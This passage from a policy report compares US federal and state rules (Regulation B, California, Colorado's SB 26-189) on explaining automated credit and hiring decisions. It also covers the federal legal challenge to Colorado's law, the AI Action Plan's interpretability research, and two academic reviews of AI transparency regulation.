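| Regulation B | A lender refuses credit, by any method | The principal reasons | Check the reasons and apply again |
| California's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | Its purpose, how it processed her data, the role of its output and whether a person reviewed it | Opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person |
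| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Its role, and certain personal data about her | Correct the data and ask for human review |

If all three rules covered the loan applicant, they would complement one another. Regulation B would give her the reasons "debt" and "length of employment". In California, the business would also have to tell her how it processed her data and that nobody reviewed the score. In Colorado, she could find the wrongly recorded late payment in her data and have it corrected, although this alone would not get her the loan.

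Legal 500 does not list a duty to disclose the principal reasons for a decision among the requirements of SB 26-189, so the replacement appears to give people less explanation of decisions outside lending than the 2024 Act would have. An unsuccessful job applicant could learn that a score strongly influenced the employer's decision without learning what lowered the score.

### The federal challenge to state laws

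The Trump administration opposes many state laws on AI. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an Act of Congress to override one.

In April 2026 the Justice Department intervened in a federal lawsuit against Colorado's original AI Act. On 27 April the court approved an agreed order that temporarily stops Colorado's attorney general from enforcing that Act or its replacement. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the plaintiff's request for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff must file that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules for applying the law.

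As a result, the duties could exist for a time without the attorney general being able to enforce them. If Colorado adopted its rules on 15 December 2026, the plaintiff would have until 12 January 2027 to file. If the court then ruled on 12 March, the attorney general could act only on violations after 26 March. An organisation that failed to send a required description in January would have broken the law but would not risk state enforcement for it.

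Colorado had scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, and Legal 500 reported in November 2026 that the rulemaking was still under way. The court had not struck down the law, which was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The lawsuit and the order concern Colorado, so they do not suspend California's rules.

In a draft policy statement, the FTC calls it potentially deceptive for developers to steer an AI system's outputs towards undisclosed objectives. It separately argues that state restrictions affecting the accuracy of AI outputs may conflict with federal consumer law. This argument seems weaker against duties to explain, because a lender can describe the role of a score without changing the score. Public comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the statement was still a proposal in mid-October.

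### Interpretability in the AI Action Plan

The same administration supports research on explaining AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 observed that developers understand in general how large language models work but often cannot explain why one produced a particular output. This makes the models' behaviour hard to predict, so they are difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

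The plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme to make AI systems more interpretable, easier to control and more resistant to attack, in collaboration with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. It also proposed events at which university researchers would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. DARPA's earlier programme had concentrated on users of AI, including soldiers and analysts, whereas the new proposal is closer to mechanistic interpretability. The proposal gives no new right to people who are refused a loan or a job.

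### Two comparisons with Europe

Nannini and colleagues compared official EU, American and British documents as of early 2023. They found that policymakers often relied on coarse ideas of explanation and treated it mainly as a tool for managing risk. In their account, American policy combined large investments in research with loose regulation, while Britain had detailed guidance but little enforcement. They wanted policymakers to define explanations more clearly, consider whether organisations can provide them and people can use them, and make someone accountable for them.

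Nannini and colleagues were also critical of the EU. In September 2022 a committee of the European Parliament proposed adding a right to an explanation to the draft AI Act, covering the decision procedure, its main parameters and the input data. The member states' text of November 2022 did not include it. Nannini and colleagues concluded that the changes favoured traceability and oversight over the demands of users. That was a fair description of the draft, but the final Act of 2024 includes a right to an explanation in Article 86, and the CJEU has since recognised one under the GDPR. Europe moved towards their recommendations, while the American documents they examined remained voluntary, except for a 2022 bill that would have required companies to assess their automated systems, which did not become law.

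In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, accepted for publication in June 2024, Sloane and Wüllhorst examined 129 laws and proposals from July 2016 to October 2023. Of these, 116 were American, 11 European and two Canadian. Just over half of the 129 came from states or comparable regional governments, and 22% from local ones. These numbers show how active American legislators were, but they don't measure how much those legislators required, because the sample includes bills that never passed and a Californian city's ordinance on surveillance technology counts the same as a national law.

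Sloane and Wüllhorst found six recurring ways of making AI transparent: human involvement, assessments, audits, disclosures, inventories of systems, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Only disclosures would naturally include an explanation to an affected person. Most of the others provide information to regulators or the organisation itself, as California's risk assessments do.

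Both reviews focus on rules written for AI. Sloane and Wüllhorst excluded general laws that do not explicitly address AI, and Nannini and colleagues considered documents from 2018 onwards. Regulation B meets neither review's criteria, because it does not mention AI and its duty to give reasons dates from the 1970s. However, it gives American borrowers a stronger right to reasons than any of the federal AI principles.
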